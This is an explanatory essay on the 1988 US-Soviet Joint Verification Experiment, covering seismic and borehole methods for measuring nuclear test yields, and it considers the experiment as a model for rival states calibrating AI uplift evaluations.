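# The 1988 US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment as a model for rival states calibrating AI evaluations

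## What was the Joint Verification Experiment, and why is AI testing compared to it?

The Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) was a pair of underground nuclear explosions in 1988. Scientists from both the United States and the Soviet Union measured the size of each explosion on site. The first took place on 17 August at the Nevada Test Site, and the second in September at the Semipalatinsk Test Site in Soviet Kazakhstan. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 capping the size of such explosions, but they still disagreed about how to verify compliance. In 1987 they sent senior specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to let their experts judge the accuracy of each other's measuring methods by trying them on real explosions, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation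 Studies. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Each country was to bring its own equipment to both sites, according to the centre's anniversary account, *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. That August the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that 45 Soviet personnel were working in Nevada.

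In 2025 and 2026, several writers on artificial intelligence cited the experiment as a precedent for the United States and China. Both countries build AI models that might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and each has reason to want to know how much the other's models would help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, has argued that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities could be among the most valuable results of US–China talks on AI. But a shared test is of little use to a government that does not believe the other side's results, a problem the United States and the Soviet Union had with nuclear explosions in 1988.

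### The treaty and its limit

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) on 3 July 1974. It set a limit of 150 kt on both countries' underground nuclear weapons tests, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

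The number had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and before the Soviets could reply Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because the defense secretary back in Washington insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. (Van der Vink worked at a seismology consortium and Paine at an environmental group, and both are sharp critics of how the Reagan administration handled the treaty. That is worth bearing in mind where they assign motives.)

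The limit took effect in April 1976. The delay gave negotiators time to finish a companion treaty on explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation, and it let both countries test larger weapon designs for almost two years. Because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, the terms tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision officials nicknamed the "whoops" clause. A protocol also required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, along with other data, so that the other could correct its estimates.

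Ratification took until 1990. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing. Later, some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions well enough, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Having signed, both countries had a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and both said they were complying. Between the day the limit took effect and the treaty's ratification, the United States set off some 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union 278. The Senate gave its unanimous consent on 25 September 1990. The exchange of test data came in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. Until then, the United States estimated Soviet yields with a method it had never been able to try on a Soviet explosion of known size.

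### Measuring, calibrating and verifying

The word "verification" in the experiment's name conflates measurement, calibration and verifying compliance, which are separate steps in a boxing weigh-in. The official measures by reading the boxer's weight on the scale. Calibration means correcting a measuring method by trying it on something whose true value is known or agreed, as when the official puts a certified 20-kilogram weight on the scale before the boxer arrives and adjusts the dial until it reads 20. The official verifies compliance by ruling that the boxer is under the limit and may fight. Besides a reading, that ruling requires someone to set the limit and someone to decide what to do about a boxer who is slightly over it.

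The same scale shows the two ways a measurement can go wrong. Suppose the boxer really weighs 70 kg and the scale reads 72.1, then 71.8, then 72.1. The variation between readings is random error, and the 2 kg gap between their average and his true weight is bias. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the bias, so a thousand readings would only make the official more confident of 72. If the limit is 71 kg, the official will wrongly disqualify the boxer, and the only remedy is to check the scale against the certified weight.

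For explosions, van der Vink and Paine give the arithmetic of the averaging. An uncertainty factor of 2 means that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150 kt explosion will fall between half that yield and twice it, 75 to 300 kt. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor K, and their random errors are independent, then combining them gives a factor of

F = K^(1/√Z).

Three methods, each with an uncertainty factor of 2, therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5, which narrows the range to roughly 100 to 225 kt. The formula covers only random error. If all three methods rely on the same wrong assumption about the rock under the test site, combining them does not reduce the resulting error. The remedy is a calibration shot. The host country determines the explosion's yield separately, by radiochemical analysis, and announces it so that others can compare it with their own instrument readings.

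The 1988 experiment was mostly about calibration. Two teams applied their methods to the same explosions and could see how far their readings differed. Neither explosion tested whether anyone had cheated. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) defines verification between states as determining whether observed behaviour is consistent with restrictions that both parties have accepted. Better instruments help with that, up to a point. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a complete test ban in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and no seismologist had derived either. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, Daley argues that evidence can narrow the range of reasonable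 answers without settling which one to choose. Two governments could therefore agree on every reading and still disagree about whether one of them had complied.

### What an uplift evaluation measures

The AI counterpart of yield is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. An uplift evaluation estimates this difference. The most direct kind is a controlled trial, in which evaluators randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. The evaluators then compare the results. If 30 percent of the people with the model succeed and 20 percent of those without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a substitute, such as testing the model itself with exam questions on laboratory work.

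If American and Chinese evaluators test the same model and one team reports a large uplift while the other finds hardly any, neither need be lying. Chance alone can produce the gap when the groups of volunteers are small, and larger groups would shrink it. Other causes push a team's results in the same direction every time. One is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that instructing models to "think step by step" significantly improved their performance on many tasks. A team that did not know this technique would have underrated every model it tested. The paper also points to overlap between a test's questions and the model's training text, which makes the model look more capable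 than it is. A model may also perform differently on a test in Chinese than on one in English. The choice of volunteers can affect results too, since a chemistry graduate and a beginner have different amounts to gain from a model's help.

All of these are biases, like the two kilograms on the scale, and a team cannot tell from its own results how large its bias is. It is also politically convenient for a government to report a low figure for its own model and a high one for a rival's. A government that receives a surprising number from the other side therefore cannot easily tell whether the bias is an honest error or politically motivated. Washington and Moscow were in much the same position when they argued over Soviet yields. Testing one model side by side would at least show how large the gap between the two methods is, and the teams could then look for its cause.

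### Who has drawn the comparison

The comparison is a natural one, but less has been written about it than one might expect. Bucknall and colleagues, who examined which areas of technical AI safety rivals could work on together at acceptable risk to themselves, mention the experiment in one sentence of their introduction. They present it as a case of Cold War rivals collaborating on verification methods in a way that helped advance arms control, and cite a fact sheet on the treaty. Their ranking fits the precedent a little poorly, because they judge joint work on evaluations, the nearest thing in AI to what the two teams did in 1988, to be harder for rivals than research on verification mechanisms or drafting shared protocols.

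Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area). She recommends that such a project include a team to develop ways of checking compliance with future treaties, and she cites the experiment as evidence that adversaries have cooperated on such tools while competing on the technology itself. She describes the experiment as having developed and tested seismic monitoring techniques. Scientists did take seismic readings, but her description leaves out the main method, which used a cable in a hole close to the explosion. The omission matters because a seismic station can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away without the testing country's permission, while the cable method requires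 it. A government that wanted to test a rival's unreleased AI model would also need the rival's permission.

The third mention is in Amodo (2026), *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds prototypes for checking what AI chips are doing. It wrote the paper after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government, on 28 July 2026, to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The paper mentions the experiment once, at the end, as an inspiration for technology that would spare the two countries from having "to naively trust one another". Amodo mostly wants to prove what computers are doing, for example that a data centre is running a finished model and not training a new one. It also wants to prove that the model in use is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. Its tools might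 establish which model is running, but whether a pass means anything depends on how the evaluation is calibrated.

Other writers compare AI with nuclear verification in general but say little or nothing about the experiment. Panda's essay includes a photograph of the two flags flying over the Nevada test tower, but his opening account of verification does not discuss the event. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, an article in Tech Policy Press, calls US–Soviet collaboration on verification technology instructive, "while not completely analogous". Daley calls for joint technical testing before treaty positions harden, which is similar in spirit to the 1988 experiment, but his precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the comprehensive test ban.

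The three sources that name the experiment in their arguments share an underlying claim, stated more sharply here than in any of them, that rivals who measure the same thing together can trust each other's methods without trusting each other. None of them examines what the teams measured, how well their readings agreed, or whether the agreement changed anyone's mind.

This may not carry over to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since experts argued for more than a decade over the size of Soviet explosions even though yield is a physical quantity. Still, each explosion had one true yield on which good methods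 should converge, and it is much less clear that a model has one true uplift.

The other doubt comes from people who took part. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", and ranked it above any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, thought the most important outcome was that both sides came to trust each other. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies preserves both remarks. If they were right, the experiment is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears, because the scientists were coming to trust the methods and each other at the same time, and nobody ran a version in which they compared readings without meeting.

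## Why did the two governments disagree about the size of Soviet explosions?

Before 1988, no American had measured a Soviet nuclear test at the test site. US analysts estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, and most of the disagreement with Moscow arose from one term in the equation they used. That term corrects for the difference between the rock under Nevada and the rock under Kazakhstan. American seismologists had good evidence of the size of this correction by the mid-1970s, but the US government adopted a correction about half as large.

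### From ground wave to kilotons

An underground explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in all directions at once, and the push travels away as a compressional wave, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists call it a P wave, for "primary", because it reaches a distant station first. The procedure for estimating yield from it appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the body that advised Congress on technical questions. An analyst measures the wave's largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, from peak to trough, and the time that one cycle takes. The body-wave magnitude (mb) is then

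mb = log(amplitude / period) + distance correction,

with the amplitude in nanometres and the logarithm to base 10. A wave ten times as large therefore has a magnitude one unit higher.

Stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion because the rock beneath them can amplify or weaken the waves. Individual readings typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting for each station's known bias reduces that to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging many stations reduces it further, so measuring the magnitude was never the main problem.

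The hard part is the conversion to yield:

mb = A + B log(yield) + site bias.

Analysts have to derive the constants A and B from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, because Moscow had announced very few yields. The US government kept its values of A and B secret, so outside seismologists had to work out their own. B is about 0.8, so an error of only 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

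### The hot rock under Nevada

Nevada lies in a geologically young region that the motion of the Pacific and North American plates is still deforming. The upper mantle beneath the test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold, stable rock, which transmits the waves strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore produces a larger magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada, and the Nevada formula overestimates its size. The French tests did not help correct this error, because the rock under the Algerian site also seems to be hot.

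The United States had seen the Nevada formula overestimate one of its own explosions. In 1965 it exploded a device named LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island where the mantle is cooler than Nevada's. The announced yield was 80 kt, but according to van der Vink and Paine, the formula gave 300 kt when applied to the P waves that distant stations recorded.

A worked example shows how much the correction matters. Most of the large Soviet tests under the treaty took place at Shagan River, a part of the Semipalatinsk site. For explosions there, the Columbia University seismologist Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, obtained the relation

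mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log(yield).

Suppose a test registers magnitude 6.2, about the highest that Soviet tests reached under the treaty. Then

log(yield) = (6.2 − 4.48) / 0.79 = 2.18,

and the yield is about 150 kt, exactly at the limit. This relation already includes a site bias of 0.35 relative to Nevada. An analyst who ignored the bias would use 4.13 in place of 4.48, get 2.62 for the logarithm, and report about 420 kt. One who corrected for half of it would use 4.305 and report about 250 kt. All three analysts have the same recording in front of them.

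The example assumes that the slope, B, is the same at both sites. That seems about right for large explosions, since the Nevada line in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) has a slope of 0.80. But that line is lower than the one in the example, so a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to about 630 kt. At 150 kt, it is roughly 0.5 magnitude units below the Shagan River line. This may be partly because most US tests took place in softer rock than the Soviet ones, which according to Sykes brings the overall difference to between 0.4 and 0.5.

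Seismologists could estimate the bias without going to Kazakhstan. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot zone, so yield estimates based on them should depend much less on the site. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used these waves to calibrate the P-wave estimates and confirmed that the bias was large. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of estimate for 33 Soviet explosions. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, P waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. Correcting for a bias of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, made the estimates agree. Hot rock also slows P waves down, and the arrival times that a station at Semipalatinsk had published for decades also suggested a bias of 0.45 there.

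A further check came from US intelligence, which had estimated by non-seismic means that the warheads on several new Soviet missiles yielded 300 to 600 kt. If the bias is 0.2, the estimated yields of five large explosions at Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect are 600 to 800 kt, and no known Soviet warhead was that size. A bias of 0.35 lowers the estimates to 400 to 500 kt. The argument assumes that the Soviets tested these warheads at full yield, so it is only suggestive.

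### Half a correction

After the limit took effect in April 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the US network for monitoring nuclear tests, began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but according to van der Vink and Paine, it recommended one about half as large as the seismic data indicated. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2, when evidence at the time supported at least 0.40.

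The panel regarded this as the cautious choice. A monitoring agency whose main fear is missing a violation has reason to prefer a correction that is too small, which can make a legal test look illegal, to one that is too large, which can make an illegal test look legal. But other officials used the same estimates to decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and deliberately high estimates are misleading for that purpose. With a bias of 0.2, the magnitude 6.2 test in the example has an estimated yield of about 230 kt.

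Soviet tests soon reached that magnitude. The largest registered about 5.8 just after the limit took effect, and the maximum rose to 6.2 over the next few years. In Washington this looked like cheating. Those who believed the Soviets were cheating put the yields of the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 between 260 and 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, while Sykes and Cifuentes concluded that all seven were close to 150 kt. President Reagan's March 1987 report to Congress called a number of Soviet tests "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty, a charge his administration made repeatedly.

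In June 1988 a House committee asked William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, to explain the charge. He answered that the United States wanted to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he said. By that reasoning, any imprecise measurement of a country's compliance would count as evidence of a violation.

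### What "a factor of two" meant

Officials described seismic estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to a factor of two. In early 1987, Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the US side in the testing talks, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test the United States estimated at 150 kt might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300 kt or as low as 75 kt.

The 95 percent is the chance that the yield lies somewhere in the whole range, and yields near the middle are far more likely than those at the ends. Half of all estimates for a 150 kt explosion would fall between 118 and 190 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300 kt explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading as 150 kt or less. The chance that two such explosions in a row would both read that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was 1 in 64,000. A senator could easily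 have misread the range to mean that tests at twice the limit would probably go unnoticed.

Those last two figures make seismology look more reliable than it was. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the errors on different tests are independent, and according to the same study, most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields near 150 kt was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the site. If the Americans had overcorrected for the bias, their estimates for every Soviet test would have been too low. But Soviet planners would have needed to know that the correction was too large to exploit this, and the correction actually in force was too small.

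Random error is little help to a country that wants to cheat, because it can make an explosion look larger as easily as smaller. A 300 kt explosion is as likely to be measured above 600 kt as below 150 kt. When Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan raised this at a hearing, Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed that an explosion of 300 or 350 kt "could very well look 450 or 500". Random error can also make an honest country look guilty, so a few high readings should have been expected from a country testing right up to the 150 kt limit. If the Soviet Union had set off 20 explosions at exactly 150 kt, there would have been a 92 percent chance of at least one being measured at 225 kt or more.

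The factor of two was also out of date. It described estimates from P waves alone, and seismologists had since learned to use Rayleigh waves and Lg waves, which travel trapped in the Earth's crust. By the averaging formula given earlier, adding a second independent method cuts a factor of 2.0 to 1.6, and a third cuts it to 1.5. In practice the methods are unequal. At the Nevada site, P-wave magnitude had an uncertainty factor of 1.45, Lg waves 1.74, and seismic moment, a measure of the force at the source, 2.13. When analysts weight independent methods by their precision, the combined factor F follows from

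1/(ln F)² = 1/(ln 1.45)² + 1/(ln 1.74)² + 1/(ln 2.13)²,

which gives 1.33. The Pentagon's own research agency, DARPA, reported the same figure when it combined the three measures for US explosions. The weakest method on its own is worse than a factor of two, and adding it still helps a little.

### The case for stricter accuracy

The administration's argument was stronger than its statistics suggested. A country could cheat without making a 300 kt test look like 150 kt, as long as the estimate was too low to support a convincing accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded this and compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where police ignore a reading of 58.7 but write a ticket at 65. By that standard, the United States would have needed an estimate of 180 to 190 kt before concluding that a violation had probably taken place. Because the treaty forgave one or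 two slight, unintended breaches a year, there was some room for an occasional test moderately above the limit.

Barker argued that such a test would have mattered more militarily in the 1980s than in 1974. In 1974, Soviet missile warheads were much larger than anything a test slightly over the limit could help develop. By the 1980s most were in the 500 kt range, so he thought a violation at 300 to 450 kt could no longer be considered militarily unimportant.

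Supporters outside government made a different argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from a conservative think tank, called any figure for the bias an educated guess at best, but argued that the bias would be the same for all tests at one site, so analysts could reliably compare those tests with one another. By this comparison, Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. Either the later tests were near 300 kt or the earlier ones were under 75 kt. The paper dismissed the second possibility as incredible because Moscow would have used less than half its allowance for almost three years.

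The comparison is roughly sound as seismology, but the conclusion rests on a guess about Soviet behaviour that appears to have been wrong. By Sykes's estimates, the Soviet Union set off nothing above 120 kt at Shagan River between July 1973 and June 1979, so the period of smaller tests began almost a year before the two governments signed the treaty. Some seismologists suspected that the later rise came from moving high-yield tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan.

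The sceptics were closer to being right about how uncertain the bias was. In 1991, after two decades of argument over a single number for the whole site, Sykes found that the bias varied even within Shagan River, by 0.145 magnitude units between the south-western and north-eastern parts. By his formula relating magnitude to yield, that difference is enough to change an estimate by a factor of about 1.5. He concluded that estimating yields from P waves to better than a factor of 1.4 required different calibration curves for different parts of the site.

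The change in the required accuracy is harder to defend. In 1974 the US government judged a factor of two good enough, using a looser definition that equals about 2.5 by the later convention. By 1987 the acceptable factor was 1.3. This was also the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, the cable method that the administration wanted to use at Soviet test sites, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the standard had been chosen to fit the instrument. Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that the doubts about verification served to hold off a complete test ban.

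### The 1988 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment published its study in May 1988, three months before the joint explosion in Nevada. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150 kt limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected, at 90 percent confidence, from explosions of 150 kt or less. The study reproduced calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. P waves alone gave an average yield of 152.7 kt and a maximum of 176 kt. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered the average to 149.7 kt and the maximum to 161 kt.

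The study concluded that existing seismic methods, properly combined, could already measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. With calibration, they could reach 1.3, the accuracy they had achieved in Nevada and that CORRTEX was supposed to provide. Soviet seismologists said they achieved 1.2 at their own site. For tests below about 50 kt, the United States would need instruments inside the Soviet Union to achieve 1.3, because the extra waves might be too weak to reach stations outside the country.

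Administration witnesses told a House subcommittee in June that the study was "flawed" and that nobody should use it to challenge the course of the negotiations. The committee asked for technical evidence but received none. The chairman said so in a foreword to the published hearing, a step that van der Vink and Paine call unprecedented.

Their account of this episode is not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the study. Sykes sat on its advisory panel and Evernden took part in its workshops, so the main published critics of the violation charges were not working separately. Evidence from Lawrence Livermore is more useful, because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to excuse Soviet cheating. Nordyke told the Senate in February 1987 that Livermore's statistical studies found Soviet testing consistent with the 150 kt limit. Michael May, also of Livermore, had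 written earlier that internal documents there reported no evidence of cheating.

That still leaves room for small violations. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kt for the largest Soviet tests. They expected the excess to disappear once seismologists understood the details better, but in 1987 this had not been shown. Sykes's more precise estimates were lower. He found five explosions above 150 kt between 1976 and mid-1988, the largest at 170, and judged all of them consistent with compliance. He also said his method could not rule out an excess of 10 percent or less. A test above about 190 kt would have stood out, and the only one he found at Shagan River dated from 1973.

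### Why nobody had calibrated the site

The treaty's protocol already provided for an exchange of test yields, which would have let American seismologists work out the bias directly. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the Senate held back partly because some senators doubted the seismic estimates. Their doubts therefore helped block the data that might have resolved them. The two governments could have ended this deadlock whenever both wanted to, as they finally did in June 1988, with the treaty still unratified.

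Even then, it was unclear whether to believe the numbers. The Heritage Foundation had warned in 1984 that the Soviet Union could supply false yields to make all its tests look smaller, and that the exchange would give it an official channel for misinformation. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that the treaty offered no independent way to check the yields and that many experts therefore doubted their value.

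Some later evidence suggests that Soviet figures of this kind were honest. In 1989 Soviet authors published the yields of some old explosions, and Sykes found that a relation he had derived without those figures agreed closely with them. For two tests in late 1972 that the Soviet authors put at 165 and 140 kt, his estimates were 154 and 138 kt. The US government could not have known this in 1984, and it was unlikely to let a rival it suspected of breaking the treaty supply the calibration.

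The objection would not apply to a yield that the Americans had measured themselves. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that US scientists measure an explosion at the Soviet test site with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, and that Soviet scientists do the same in Nevada.

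## How was an explosion measured from a borehole beside it?

CORRTEX, the cable method, measures an explosion during its first three thousandths of a second, starting about ten metres away. Over that distance the shock wave crosses only rock that visiting scientists can drill into and sample, so the hot mantle that misled the seismologists has no effect on the result. But the visitors have to spend weeks at the test site, close to a weapon whose design the host wants to keep secret.

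### The phases of an underground explosion

Most American tests of the 1980s took place at the bottom of a vertical shaft, 250 to 650 metres down. Crews lowered the nuclear device and its instruments in canisters up to 15 metres long, then filled the shaft with sand, gravel and plugs. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, divides what happens next into three phases. (Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, also did the analysis behind the Office of Technology Assessment's account of the method, so the two are not independent.)

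The nuclear reactions heat the device to about ten million degrees within a microsecond or so. The device and the nearest rock turn into a bubble of gas at hundreds of millions of times atmospheric pressure. The bubble expands, opens a cavity and drives a shock wave outward.

In the hydrodynamic phase that follows, the shock is so strong that solid rock flows like a liquid. For a 150 kt explosion in granite, this phase lasts about 3 milliseconds, until the shock front is about 30 metres from the centre. In the final phase, the shock weakens, first cracking the rock and then only shaking it. Typically less than 5 percent of the explosion's energy remains to travel away as seismic waves.

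Each phase allows a different way to estimate yield. Radiochemical methods use the products of the nuclear reactions, hydrodynamic methods use the shock wave while the rock still behaves like a fluid, and seismic methods use the waves that travel farther out.

### The host's own figure

For a radiochemical estimate, chemists measure the relative amounts of different fission and fusion products left after the explosion. If they know what the device contained, they can work out how much of the fuel reacted, and so how much energy it released. The Office of Technology Assessment says this is usually more accurate than the hydrodynamic method. According to Garbin's *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS* (1989), a report from the Sandia weapons laboratory, it was also one of the techniques used to determine the official yields of Nevada tests. A country that has just tested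 a weapon therefore has a good reference value for checking other methods.

A foreign laboratory might need to know part of the weapon's design to get a precise yield from the debris. Even without that information, it could learn details of the device's design and performance that the host regards as secret. For these reasons, Lamb writes, governments do not usually consider radiochemistry for monitoring treaties. A hydrodynamic measurement lets the visitors measure the yield with their own instruments, without handling any debris or relying on the host's announced yield.

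### Timing a cable as it shortens

Before the test, a crew drills a second shaft, called a satellite hole, parallel to the one that holds the device and slightly deeper. For a 150 kt explosion, the lower end of this hole must pass within about 10 metres of the device, some 650 metres underground. The crew lowers a coaxial cable into the satellite hole, and the top of the cable connects to a recorder on the surface. Surveyors use laser or gyroscopic instruments to map the hole's exact path.

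The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable at a fixed interval of 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, reflects from the far end and returns. Multiplying the speed by half the round-trip time gives the cable's length.

When the device explodes, it emits a burst of electromagnetic energy that reaches the recorder almost at once and marks time zero. A fraction of a millisecond later, the shock front reaches the nearest point of the cable and crushes it, causing a short circuit from which pulses now reflect. As the shock front spreads, the short circuit moves up the cable towards the surface, so each pulse comes back sooner than the last.

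The recorder has measured a length of cable, and the analyst needs the radius of the shock front. If the cable hangs vertically, Pythagoras's theorem converts one into the other:

R = √(d² + (L₀ − L)²).

Here d is the horizontal distance from the device to the cable, L₀ is the length of cable from the surface to the point first crushed, and L is the length still intact. If d is 10 metres and the shock has crushed 11.3 metres of cable, the radius is 15.1 metres. Repeating the calculation for every pulse gives a curve of radius against time.

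A typical timing error in the electronics, half a billionth of a second, corresponds to only 5 centimetres in the position of the crushing point. Survey errors can be much larger. If the surveyors place the hole 11 metres from the device when it is really 10, the same 11.3 metres of crushed cable gives a radius of 15.8 metres. If the cable wanders inside its hole, the shock crushes more cable than the straight-line distance it has travelled, and so seems to be moving too fast. Technicians can catch some of these errors by putting loops in the cable at known points, because the measured length drops suddenly when the crushing point passes each loop.

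The cable also has to be the right strength. As the shock weakens in granite, it splits into a fast elastic wave and a slower main wave. Lamb reports that the elastic wave can crush even the strongest cables that American scientists had used. An analyst who mistook this wave for the main shock would overestimate the yield.

CORRTEX stands for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. In the 1970s it replaced an American technique called SLIFER, which also used a crushable cable but inferred the cable's length from the changing frequency of an electrical circuit. The Soviet Union had two techniques for tracking the shock front, named Mis (or Miz) and Contactor. Soviet equipment reportedly used a series of switches that the shock destroyed one after another. It also produced a curve of radius against time.

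### From radius to yield

To turn the curve into a yield, the Reagan administration proposed using an equation known as the Los Alamos formula:

R = a W^(1/3) (t / W^(1/3))^b.

R is the radius of the shock front in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. The constants are a = 6.29 and b = 0.475, though different groups have used different values.

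The cube roots come from a general scaling rule. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as large produces the same pattern of shock at twice the distance and twice the time. For a 150 kt explosion, the cube root of the yield is 5.31, so after 1 millisecond

R = 6.29 × 5.31 × (1 / 5.31)^0.475 = 15.1 metres.

An analyst has to go the other way, from a measured radius to an unknown yield. Collecting the powers of W gives

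R = 6.29 W^0.175 t^0.475,

and therefore

W = (R / (6.29 t^0.475))^5.7.

The survey had to be careful because of the exponent of 5.7. Doubling the yield increases the radius by only 13 percent, so a small error in the radius causes a large error in the yield. If the true radius at 1 millisecond is 15.1 metres and the analyst uses 16.1, the estimate rises from 150 kt to about 215 kt. With 14.1 metres, it falls to about 100 kt. The misplaced hole in the earlier example would give about 193 kt, enough to make a legal test look like a violation. The 5-centimetre timing error would change the estimate by only about 3 kt.

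The formula works only within a window of time, usually taken as 0.1 W^(1/3) to 0.5 W^(1/3) milliseconds. For 150 kt this is about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, when the shock front is between 11 and 24 metres from the centre. A cable much more than 10 metres away would miss the beginning of the window. Because the window depends on the yield, which is not known in advance, analysts usually guess a yield, use the matching window to make an estimate, and repeat with the new figure until the estimate matches the guess.

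Smaller explosions are harder to measure. At 10 kt the window starts at 4.5 metres, and the satellite hole has to be within about 4 metres of the device, at a typical depth of 250 metres. Drilling that accurately was at or beyond the limit of what engineers could do in 1988. The method also cannot detect a secret explosion, because somebody has to install the cable beforehand.

### Where the formula works and where it fails

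An American test in granite, code-named Piledriver, had an announced yield of 62 kt. The published shock-wave data come from the older SLIFER equipment, because CORRTEX data were still classified in 1988. Each point on the radius curve gives a separate estimate of the yield. The estimates are too high at first, near the true yield in the middle and too high again later, so they form a U when plotted against time.

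The estimate therefore depends on which points the analyst counts. Van der Vink and Paine report that estimates over a 4.5-millisecond window run from about 45 to 175 kt, with an average of 110. A narrower window, chosen from experience with that rock and size of explosion, gives 45 to 75 kt and an average of 60, very close to the announced figure. Because the choice of window alone can nearly double the estimate, two countries comparing results would do well to agree on the window before the explosion, when neither knows which choice will favour it.

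The formula did much worse for a small explosion in alluvium, the loose material washed down from the mountains around the Nevada site. Lamb scaled the data so that the correct answer would be 1 kt. The individual estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 kt, and those in the proper window averaged about 0.6. The points did not form the U that would have warned an analyst of the error. Underestimating yields would help a country that was cheating. But this kind of error was mainly associated with small, shallow tests, and a 150 kt explosion has to be at least 650 metres deep to contain its radioactive gases.

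These failures are less surprising given the formula's origin. Researchers fitted a simple curve to measurements from past explosions, nearly all in Nevada. Their experience covered alluvium, granite, basalt and several kinds of volcanic rock. In most of these, the radius of the shock depends for a short time much more on the yield than on the rock. In 1988 physicists could not explain this well, but they knew that some other rocks behaved very differently.

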